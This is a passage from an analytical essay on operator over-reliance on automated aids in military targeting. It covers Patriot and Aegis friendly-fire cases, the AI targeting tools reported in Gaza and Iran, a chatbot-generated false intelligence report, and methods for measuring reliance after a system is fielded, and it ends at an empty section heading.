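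Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, soldiers trained for the operational test of PDB-6. Hawley's team observed that the soldiers completed the scheduled training events without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, friendly shoot-downs and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Operators had many of the same problems as in Iraq, with similar results.

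This is the best evidence in the Patriot record that a test can reproduce the way crews fail in combat, but it is weaker evidence that a test can predict those failures. The test came after the war, so everyone knew what to look for. The crews were also poorly trained, and Hawley himself warns that testers using such crews can't tell whether a bad result comes from the system, the crew or both. But if the Army would have sent similarly trained crews to war, the test may have been quite a realistic forecast.

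Test planners also rewrote or restricted events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley uses the auditors' term "hollow test" for an exercise that meets the requirement to hold a test but teaches people little about the system. Leaving out the situations that crews couldn't handle would have hidden much of what a commander needed to know.

By 2017, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. However, Hawley reported that the Army had not made training much longer and still moved people out of these jobs before they became truly proficient. The same kinds of incident continued to appear in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

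### Late feedback, training and automation bias

Ding traces such accidents back to how the Pentagon buys software. In the traditional waterfall process, officials write the requirements, then contractors design and build the system, and operators give most of their feedback during testing at the end. By then the basic design is expensive to change. Ding argues that the process leads to confusing displays, leaves some dangers undiscovered and makes known faults hard to fix.

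In 1991, a Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers after a nearby Patriot failed to intercept it. The Patriot's timing became less precise when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they wrongly assumed that crews would not run the computer for so long.

The Vincennes case provides more mixed support. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, recalls arguing in the mid-1970s for a display that showed whether aircraft were climbing or descending, and says he ended up screaming at his boss. The Navy reviewed the written software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours. Ding rightly treats this as evidence of weak links between users and developers. But Jaffe gave his advice more than a decade before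 the shoot-down, which suggests that early feedback doesn't help if managers ignore it.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference in the Tornado shoot-down, because they would still have had little time or information to overrule the system. That is persuasive if the crew had only 10 seconds. Hawley blames automation bias for the shoot-downs, but Ding's argument limits how much that bias can explain, because a crew with poor friend-or-foe data had little evidence to check.

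Training is a better explanation for the F/A-18 shootdown. Without any change to the software, the tactical director could have learned that readying a launcher in automatic mode would fire it. A warning on his screen might also have prevented the mistake, so the two explanations overlap even here.

Ding's theory has the most trouble explaining why the Army knew about the classification errors but didn't teach its crews about them. Even when late feedback makes a redesign unaffordable, an instructor can still tell operators that the software sometimes mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Acquisition seems to best explain why the faults remained in the system, while training and the culture of trust explain why crews were so poorly prepared for them.

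Ding's choice of cases leaves unclear how much the development process affects the risk of accidents. He studies three accidents involving software built by the waterfall process and one successful tool developed with faster, repeated feedback. The Air Force used that tool to plan flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and its developers fixed an outage within 12 hours with help from users. Ding doesn't count the waterfall systems that had no accidents, and he acknowledges that the Kabul tool was proven on only one mission. His Patriot case draws heavily on Hawley, who also blames the waterfall process, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

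### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

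The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The Aviationist's account of it, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), reported that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" contacts. The crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthi movement in Yemen had fired drones and such missiles at the strike group that night.

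Two systems that should have identified the jets, Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) and Link 16, had been failing for weeks. IFF sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer, and Link 16 is a network over which ships and aircraft share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the operators on duty didn't know that IFF wasn't working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had just taken over. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, and found that people on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

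The missing friendly signal did not mean what the crew supposed. In an invented example, one approaching aircraft in ten is hostile, and no hostile aircraft gives a friendly reply. If working IFF fails to mark 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, an unmarked aircraft has about a 92 per cent chance of being hostile. If faulty IFF fails to mark half of them, the chance is only about 18 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator can't judge the danger without knowing whether the IFF is working.

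The label "unknown" was not a recommendation to fire. If a tester counted the missing signal as advice that the aircraft wasn't friendly, they would record a commission error, but the crew also had to conclude for themselves that it was a missile. Investigators did fault the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They blamed the commanding officer most, and found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him.

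The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser didn't challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough. It doesn't mention over-reliance. Joint training was certainly thin, as the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shoot-down operating with the strike group. An official from the group told investigators that a joint sail of only two days had left no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

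The published findings cover the crew, its training and its equipment, but not how crews behaved in earlier tests of this version of Aegis, so the case is not evidence that any particular test predicted behaviour badly. It does suggest an easily overlooked test, in which IFF fails intermittently, the shift changes without anyone mentioning the fault, and testers observe how the new crew treats an unmarked aircraft. If testers announced the failure at the start, the crew would not hold the false belief that IFF was working, which mattered on the Gettysburg.

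The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Since the shoot-down, it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives.

### Failing to predict and failing to heed

Specialists can predict the kinds of error that people will make with an automated system far better than the number or timing, Hawley argues. Even perfect test data would leave the number uncertain. Suppose Patriot mistakes one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile, crews accept a fifth of those errors, and friendly aircraft make 20,000 flights within range. The expected number of shoot-downs is

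20,000 × (1 / 2,000) × 0.2 = 2.

If the events are independent, there is still about a 14 per cent chance of no shoot-downs and a 5 per cent chance of five or more. In a real test, both rates would also be uncertain. Commanders could have learned from such a test that friendly shoot-downs were a serious risk, but not that there would be two.

The Vincennes incident was mainly a failure to predict how the crew would behave. The known trials don't seem to have included the kind of ambiguous encounter that would have shown how crews misread altitude, although Jaffe's complaint about the display, which was ignored, was a partial warning.

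The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado was largely a failure to act on test results. Testers had already seen the software mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor prepared its crews for it. Testing also failed to predict how crews would behave, because no one had measured how often they would accept the wrong label.

The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to classify. Ding attributes the false track to several radars working close together, which developers might have struggled to foresee. Commanders also introduced the standby procedure only after the Tornado shootdown, so no pre-war test could have covered how crews would use it. Commanders might have discovered the danger by rehearsing the procedure once with the launchers disarmed.

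On the Gettysburg, the warning was weeks of faults on the ship itself. According to Air Force Times, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the state of the equipment and the crews' proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have made people more questioning.

Acting on a test result also requires someone with the power to do so. After the PDB-6 test, the Army's independent evaluator concluded that current training didn't adequately prepare operators for the system's demands. When testers find a hardware or software fault, the programme manager must plan a correction, and the evaluator monitors progress. But Hawley reports that the evaluator judged it had no power to order the Army's training commands to correct training problems. His team came under enormous pressure to support a conditional release of the software,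 on the promise of later fixes. The release request described the system as sound and mostly left out the problems with its crews.

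## AI targeting and intelligence tools in Gaza and Iran

Official investigators established what the Vincennes and Patriot crews saw and did. Much less is public about the AI tools that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used against Iran, and most of it comes from anonymous officers and officials who spoke to reporters. They describe how people used the tools, sometimes in detail, but nobody has published how many wrong recommendations those users caught.

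### Lavender and the Gospel

Before the Gaza war, Israeli intelligence analysts built a "target bank" of tunnels, buildings and people largely by hand. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the work, reported in December 2024 that analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it.

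The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two AI tools to add to its list of targets faster. The Gospel searches intercepted calls, satellite images and social media for military sites such as tunnels and rocket launchers. Lavender gives each person a score for how likely he is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A person's score can rise if he shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changes his phone number. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day.

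The best-known account of how the IDF tested Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said intelligence staff had checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without researching each person. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

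The IDF denied this, saying that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that the tool was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The later Washington Post report partly contradicts both accounts.

| | +972's sources | The Washington Post's sources | The IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Marks likely militants | Scores likely militants | Cross-references intelligence |
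| Time spent on a target | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours | No figure, but analysts must examine each target independently |
| Corroboration | Often only that the target was male | Cut from two pieces of human intelligence to one, and sometimes to none | An officer must approve every recommendation |

Both review times could be right, since practice may have differed between units and from week to week, and the Post's range covers the Gospel as well as Lavender. The Post's sources also described the weak corroboration that makes the 20-second claim troubling. One said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. Another said that poorly trained soldiers had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

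A rough calculation suggests that if officers approved names in 20 seconds, the approval rules may have mattered more than the number of analysts. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 460 a day since the war began. The Post reported that the targeting centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If a third of them were on duty at any time, the centre had about five hours of staff time per target. This estimate leaves out the names from Lavender and any other work the soldiers had.

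### A test of Lavender's accuracy

The reported sample check measured the software's error rate but could not have measured how many errors people would catch. Suppose Lavender marks 10,000 people and is right about 90 per cent of them, leaving 1,000 wrong names. If analysts accept 20 per cent of those, the army approves 200 wrong targets, and if they accept 95 per cent, it approves 950. The sample check gives the same result in both cases. A test that planted known errors among the names could have shown what share of them analysts would accept.

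Checking that the target is male would catch few of these errors. If 50 of the 1,000 wrong names belong to women, an analyst who follows the rule perfectly rejects those 50 and accepts the other 950. Her wrong-advice acceptance rate would be 95 per cent even if she distrusted Lavender completely. Calling this automation bias would be misleading, because she is following an order about how much to check.

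According to +972, the accuracy check also changed how people used the software, because commanders took a good result as a reason to drop the research that analysts had been doing on each name. Any earlier measurement of how often analysts caught Lavender's errors would then have been out of date. The West Point cadets similarly followed an adviser more readily after hearing that it had passed extensive testing, though in Gaza commanders reportedly made the decision for the analysts.

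The 90 per cent figure would also apply only to the cut-off score in use at the time. If commanders lower the cut-off to get more names, they add people with weaker links to Hamas, and the share of wrong names should rise. The Post reported that some soldiers worried about a different error. The software matched faces to names accurately, but nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members.

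The Post describes one other internal test, an audit of software that processed Arabic. Former senior officers said the software misinterpreted key slang and was less accurate than a human officer. One source said Hamas members often used "batikh", or watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish this from references to the fruit. Analysts could have used the audit to learn where to look for errors. It is not public whether they heard about it or checked more carefully as a result.

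### Why Israeli personnel seemed more cautious in an experiment

These reports seem to conflict with the experiment by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, in which Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes based on information from an AI than from human officers. Shereshevsky reasonably complains that legal scholars often assert, without empirical evidence, that automation bias occurs in targeting, and that repetition is turning this assumption into conventional wisdom. Still, both the experiment and the reports from Gaza could be accurate, for several reasons.

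People in the experiment knew whether the information came from an AI, but senior commanders in the IDF reportedly did not. The Post's sources said an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. Without knowing which targets came from AI, a commander who distrusts it can't treat those targets differently.

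Soldiers in Gaza also worked under orders. Commanders had told analysts that one piece of corroboration, or none, was enough, and an analyst who stopped to research each name would have slowed the campaign. Participants in the experiment could hesitate over a strike without consequences.

In the experiment, aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In Gaza, commanders had reportedly largely decided in advance how much collateral damage to accept. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimony, told the Post that the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. The IDF says its assessments of collateral damage comply with the law. If the testimony is right, an analyst's own reluctance had less influence on the decision.

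The experiment also measured officers' preference for human sources, but officers could prefer human sources and still approve most of the AI's wrong targets. The press reports describe how little the AI's recommendations were checked.

Finally, the people who talk to reporters may not be typical, because soldiers who were disturbed by what they saw have more reason to speak than those who spent five hours on each target. Participants in a university study may present themselves as more careful than they are at work.

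Hidden sources and wartime approval rules seem the most persuasive of these explanations, because either could let errors through even when individuals are cautious. Researchers could test them by repeating the experiment, withholding the source of the information from some participants and giving others the reported wartime rule.

Shereshevsky worries mainly that targeting software could increase destruction even if operators rejected every wrong target. He argues that armed forces used to leave many lawful targets alone partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all, and that software that finds dozens a day removes that limit.

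### Maven before the war with Iran

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised with the Maven targeting software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. Public accounts of these exercises mostly concern speed and staffing. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the efficiency of a cell of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

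Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, puts Maven's rate of recognising objects at roughly 60 per cent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. On these figures, a soldier who accepted all of Maven's tank identifications would have been less accurate than one who ignored them. The software has probably improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026.

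The corps could have tested reliance well, since a system that errs on 40 per cent of tanks gives soldiers many errors to catch. No published result shows how many they caught. The exercises show that Maven made a small team much faster, but not whether the team could still recognise a bad target at that speed.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor's (2026) analysis for Newsweek, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has shown that the targets struck were the ones Maven suggested, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate how often commanders accepted its suggestions. Planners had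 kept files on many Iranian sites for years, and Maven may have suggested other targets that commanders rejected or postponed.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 to nearly 200 people, including at least 120 children.

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Military Times reported that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall between the building and the compound by 2016, and the school had its own website. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the mistake went uncorrected. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in a digital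 tool, but that tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years but did not update the database. These details come from anonymous people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation.

So the wrong information was in American files long before the war, and an officer using the database without AI could have approved the same target. AI could have contributed in several ways, and the evidence for each is very different.

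| Possible contribution of AI | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| AI software selected the school as a target | No published finding. The site was already in the target database |
| Staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and it raised no alert | Anonymous officials, as reported by Bloomberg |
| AI helped to set a pace that left too little time for checks | Officials say that orders for an overwhelming assault shortened the time. AI's share is unknown |

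Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's report, in which officials said investigators had found that heavy dependence on AI was a contributing factor, along with faulty intelligence and old images. The most specific claim, about missing alerts, is that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied on Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

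Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Palantir and the officials could both be right. If Maven wasn't built to check the age of intelligence, it worked as designed when it raised no alert, and the staff were relying on a function it didn't have, which would still be an omission error. Former officials told O'Connor something similar about the war in general. They said the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Over-reliance on AI is a form of human error, so attributing a failure to human error doesn't rule out over-reliance.

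Exercises in which soldiers check whether Maven has found a real tank would not reveal this failure. Testers would have to leave an outdated record in the target database, keep the newer image available elsewhere, and see whether anyone looked for it when the software raised no alert. Training might not help much, since teaching people about automation bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's study.

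According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These could prevent another Minab. They could also make staff less careful about targets the tools don't flag, which would matter if the tools miss some kinds of outdated records.

No published official finding shows that AI played a part in the strike. The available evidence is a press account of an unreleased investigation, based on anonymous officials, and the company disputes that its software was to blame. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted it in April, the Los Angeles Times reported. In July, CNN reported a delay to an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans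 to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said the report was nearly complete. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, and by late November it had released no findings. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that legal conclusion doesn't establish how the staff used Maven.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

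In September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's wrong answer nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) relies on anonymous sources. Many outlets repeated the story, but they were retelling CNN's investigation and do not corroborate it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

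Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives a detailed version of the sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
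4. Commanders treated the report as reliable. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the boarding off.

The analyst made a commission error at the third step by passing on the chatbot's wrong advice. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the intelligence. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* explains that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. There is therefore no way to tell what tests it had passed, and the Pentagon's operational test manual doesn't cover chatbots.

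The officers who received the report saw a document in the usual format, with nothing to show that its central claim came from a chatbot. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian retelling of the CNN story, military officials trust this format. They had good reason to, since until recently somebody had to read and weigh the intelligence to write such a report. The second use of AI made the report look like the product of that work, which may not have taken place.

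An invented example shows how much the missing label matters. Suppose an officer receives 100 reports, 80 from human analysts and 20 from chatbots. Five per cent of the human reports and 30 per cent of the chatbot reports are wrong, which makes four errors from the humans and six from the chatbots. The officer has time to check 20 reports and finds every error in those she checks.

| What the officer knows | Which reports she checks | Errors found, on average |
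|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | Any 20 | 2 of 10 |
| Which reports came from a chatbot | Those 20 | 6 of 10 |

Without the label, she can at best treat every report as 90 per cent reliable, which overrates the chatbots' reports and slightly underrates the humans'. However well she understands the AI's weaknesses, she can't calibrate her reliance on it, and training her about automation bias wouldn't help much, because she doesn't know that she is using an automated aid. The IDF's senior commanders reportedly had the same problem.

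If nearly all reports eventually involve some AI, an officer will learn little from a label that only discloses its use. She would need to know which claims came from a chatbot and whether anyone had checked them against the original intelligence.

Officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. How reassuring this is depends on why they rechecked the evidence. If every boarding requires such a check, the safeguard worked as intended and would probably work again, but if one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. The reason for the check does not appear in any of the public accounts. Boarding a Chinese ship is also unusually risky, which gave officials more reason to recheck. They might not have rechecked an equally false report about a warehouse in Iran that was one of hundreds of targets that day.

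CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Several told CNN that younger analysts in particular are used to these tools and less likely to question them. This is their impression rather than a measurement, and the evidence from pilots and radiologists on whether experience helps is mixed.

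One false report is also little evidence of how often such errors occur. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Use on that scale could produce many false reports even if analysts catch almost every wrong answer. If they catch few, the near-boarding may be one of many errors, and the one that came closest to disaster.

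### What nobody has recorded in public

No public log from Gaza or Iran records how often operators accepted or rejected these tools' advice, or which advice was right. The known cases come from sources who thought something had gone wrong, so the errors that people caught are missing, as they are from the Patriot record.

The armed forces may not have the figures either. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a congressional hearing in 2026 that the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the improper targeting of civilians, Military Times reported. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, asked how far the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Both are outside observers and may not know what records the military keeps. In March, more than 120 House Democrats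 asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly.

In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for data about it. The law requires the department to report on civilian casualties each year but doesn't specifically require it to state whether AI contributed. Outsiders with a complete list of mistaken strikes might therefore still not know which ones began with an AI recommendation.

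## Measuring reliance after a system is fielded

An armed force would need the kind of records missing from Gaza and Iran to check a pre-war forecast of operator behaviour. It has to record what operators did with the aid's advice and then find out which advice was wrong. Software can do most of the recording, but finding the errors requires people, and for some targets it may be impossible while the war lasts.

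Suppose the army has now fielded its vehicle-labelling aid. The figures for it are again invented.

### What to log

The system can keep logging each label, response and response time, as it did in testing, because storage is cheap. Response times can give an early warning. If the typical time per label falls from 20 seconds to four, analysts have probably stopped opening the video. But a long response time may only mean that an analyst answered the phone with a label on the screen, and four seconds may be enough for a bus in bright sunlight. If analysts learn that supervisors read the times, some will wait before pressing "accept".

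The log shows the aid's influence only if it also records the judgement each analyst made before seeing the label. Suppose analysts accept 30 per cent of wrong labels. If they had already made the same mistake unaided on 25 per cent of the wrongly labelled pictures, the pictures are hard to classify and the aid did little harm. If they had made it on only 5 per cent, the aid caused most of the errors.

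Asking analysts for a first judgement on every label would slow them down and, as Kunar's experiment suggests, probably change their behaviour. The army could instead ask for one on a random one in 20 labels. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, it would then need 12,000 labels to collect 30 wrong ones for which an analyst had given a first judgement.

Some systems are also hard to audit. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve the model's human-readable reasoning along with its logs. That would help engineers repair the software, but an audit of reliance only has to establish what the screen showed, what the analyst did and what the vehicle was.

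### Finding the wrong advice

Independent reviewers can determine what the vehicle was in a random sample of cases. The sample must be random because ordinary investigations start from a known disaster, so they mainly find errors that somebody accepted. Reviewers should not see the aid's label or the analyst's decision, which could lead them into the same mistake. They also need evidence from another source, because a reviewer who checked the Minab school against the military's outdated target database would also have approved it as a target.

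An army might review only the labels that analysts accepted, since those lead to strikes. That measures how many accepted labels are wrong, which a commander needs to know, but it leaves out the errors that analysts caught. Here is how 10,000 labels might break down if the aid gets 5 per cent wrong and analysts accept 30 per cent of its errors and reject 5 per cent of its correct labels.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
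|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 9,025 | 475 |
| Wrong labels | 150 | 350 |
| Share that is wrong | 1.6% | 42% |

Reviewing only accepted labels would be falsely reassuring, because 1.6 per cent of them are wrong even though analysts let through nearly a third of the aid's errors. Sampling rejected labels as well would correct this with little extra work. A review of 600 accepted labels would find about ten errors, and a review of 50 rejected ones about 21. Scaled up to the full 10,000 labels, those results give roughly 150 accepted errors and 350 rejected ones, which means analysts accepted about 30 per cent of the aid's errors.

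At half an hour each, the 650 reviews would take one person 325 hours, or about eight working weeks. The people qualified to do them are probably other analysts, whom the army would rather keep on their usual work.

### Nine errors out of 30

Suppose a pre-deployment test predicted that analysts would accept 10 per cent of wrong recommendations. Reviewers randomly sample 600 live recommendations, accepted and rejected alike, and find that 30 were wrong. According to the log, analysts accepted nine of those 30.

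The live estimate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 to 49 per cent. If the true rate were still 10 per cent, nine or more acceptances would occur in only about one review in 500. The forecast was also uncertain, with an interval from about 6 to 15 per cent if it came from the 30-analyst test described earlier. But even a true rate of 15 per cent would produce nine or more acceptances only about 3 per cent of the time. If just six analysts had made all 30 decisions, with the same correlation of 0.1 as before, the live interval would widen to roughly 12 to 53 per cent, still above the 10 per cent forecast.

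The commander should therefore stop planning on 10 per cent. She shouldn't conclude that the rate has tripled, because the data fit anything from 1.5 to nearly 5 times the forecast. Over 10,000 recommendations, the forecast implied 50 accepted errors, while the live estimate implies 150, with an interval of about 75 to 250. If the mission can't tolerate 250, she has reason to act now, for instance by cutting the number of labels per shift or requiring a second look at blurred images. She can reverse either measure if a larger review finds a lower rate.

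She also needs to know why the forecast failed. She could have some of the analysts repeat the original test. If they again accept about 10 per cent of wrong labels, the test conditions were probably too easy or too different from live work. If they now accept 30 per cent, their habits have probably changed. Reviewers should also examine the nine accepted errors. If seven involved partly hidden vehicles, the cause may be better enemy camouflage rather than a change in the analysts.

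The count leaves out errors that nobody discovers, and accepted errors may be harder to discover than rejected ones. If an analyst rejects a label that calls a bus a launcher, the bus is still there in the next day's video, but if the analyst accepts the label and a strike follows, there may be only wreckage. If the reviewers found every error that analysts had rejected but only half of those they had accepted, they would report nine accepted out of 30, or 30 per cent, when analysts had in fact accepted 18 out of 39, or 46 per cent.

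Reviewers can at least report the cases they couldn't settle. If 40 accepted labels in the sample were unresolved and all 40 were wrong, the rate would be 49 out of 70, or 70 per cent. Counting them as correct because nobody proved them wrong would be a serious mistake. Unresolved cases are a real problem in Iran. In May 2026 the top US commander for the war said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026).

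### Silent running and staged release

Before showing anyone the labels, the army could run the aid in the background on the same video that analysts are reviewing as usual. This measures the aid's error rate on real enemy vehicles and how well analysts do without help. It can't measure reliance, because nobody sees the advice. It also requires reviewers to settle disagreements, and it delays an aid that may be better than the analysts. The comparison fails if the army treats the analysts' decisions as the truth, because a launcher that both the analysts and the software miss would count as agreement.

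The army could then give the aid to a few units before the rest. It should choose them at random and stagger their starting dates. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' caseload grew at about the time the centres introduced AI, so the researchers couldn't cleanly separate the effects of the two. If some centres had started six months later than others, a drop after each centre's starting date would have been much stronger evidence that the AI was the cause.

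Three units that each handle 200 labels a day would see about 900 wrong labels in a month at a 5 per cent error rate. That is enough to study, so the limit would be the number of cases that reviewers can settle. The main harm is to the units that wait for the aid, since some of their soldiers may die without it if it is good. Early results can also make the aid look better than it is, because the first units get more attention from the developers' engineers and know that headquarters is watching.

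The army should decide beforehand what result would justify wider release, because otherwise commanders who want the aid could easily call almost any early result encouraging. If the army required the whole 95 per cent interval to lie below 20 per cent, a review with 30 wrong labels would pass only if analysts had accepted at most one.

### False threats in airport scanners

Airports deliberately insert false threats into live work. With *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener detects it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Becker and colleagues explain that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend remedial training. Many countries require the system, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image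 Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

It gives airports a regular measurement of how often each screener misses a threat during ordinary work, which armies lack. It is less certain whether it also helps screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues say its main uses so far have been training and monitoring, and describe a direct benefit for detection as possible. Their own experiments give some support for that benefit, but the participants were students looking for letters.

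Direct evidence from airports is hard to get. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that the screener decides whether a bag goes on to a secondary search, typically a test for explosive traces and a hand search. If the screener passes a bag containing a weapon, it may fly without anybody knowing, so some errors at airports, too, are never counted.

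The false threats also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some look unrealistic, because of flaws in the image or implausible scenarios, and that this could make the system less effective. A hypothetical screener who finds 70 per cent of realistic threats and every obvious fake would score 77.5 per cent if a quarter of the images were obvious fakes.

This test measures whether a person finds a hidden object, so even a perfect version would not measure reliance on an AI. To test whether analysts accept wrong advice, the army would have to insert wrong labels.

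### Why live targeting needs substitutes

A screener who misses a false bomb harms nobody because the bomb exists only on the screen, but an analyst who accepts a false launcher label on a real bus has approved a strike on the people inside. The testers could plan to cancel the target afterwards, but other headquarters may already have copied it into their own lists, much as commanders acted on the chatbot's false report about the Chinese ship. Even purely imaginary targets can be dangerous, as in 2003, when a Patriot missile launched at a false track hit a real American aircraft. Testing for omission errors would mean hiding a true alert from people who may need it to survive.

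False targets could also make crews slower to respond to real ones. If one radar track in 1,000 is a real missile and testers add four false missiles for every 1,000 tracks, four out of five apparent missiles will be tests. A crew that knows this has good reason to hesitate, which is more dangerous than at an airport, where hesitation holds up a queue.

The army could instead replay past cases on a workstation with no connection to weapons or live target lists. Analysts would see old video with the label the aid actually gave it, in cases where reviewers have since established the true answer. An hour a month would take little of each analyst's time and put nobody at risk.

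Replay has its own biases. Analysts know that nothing will happen if they accept a wrong label. They may also remember the case, so testers should use video from another unit. Cases with a known answer are likely to be easier, too. The army can measure the effect of these biases by comparing replay with the live review. If analysts accept 12 per cent of wrong labels in replay and 30 per cent in live work, the commander knows that replay understates how often they accept wrong labels in live work. If the gap stays about the same for a year, she could use replay to track changes between reviews.

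### When to test again

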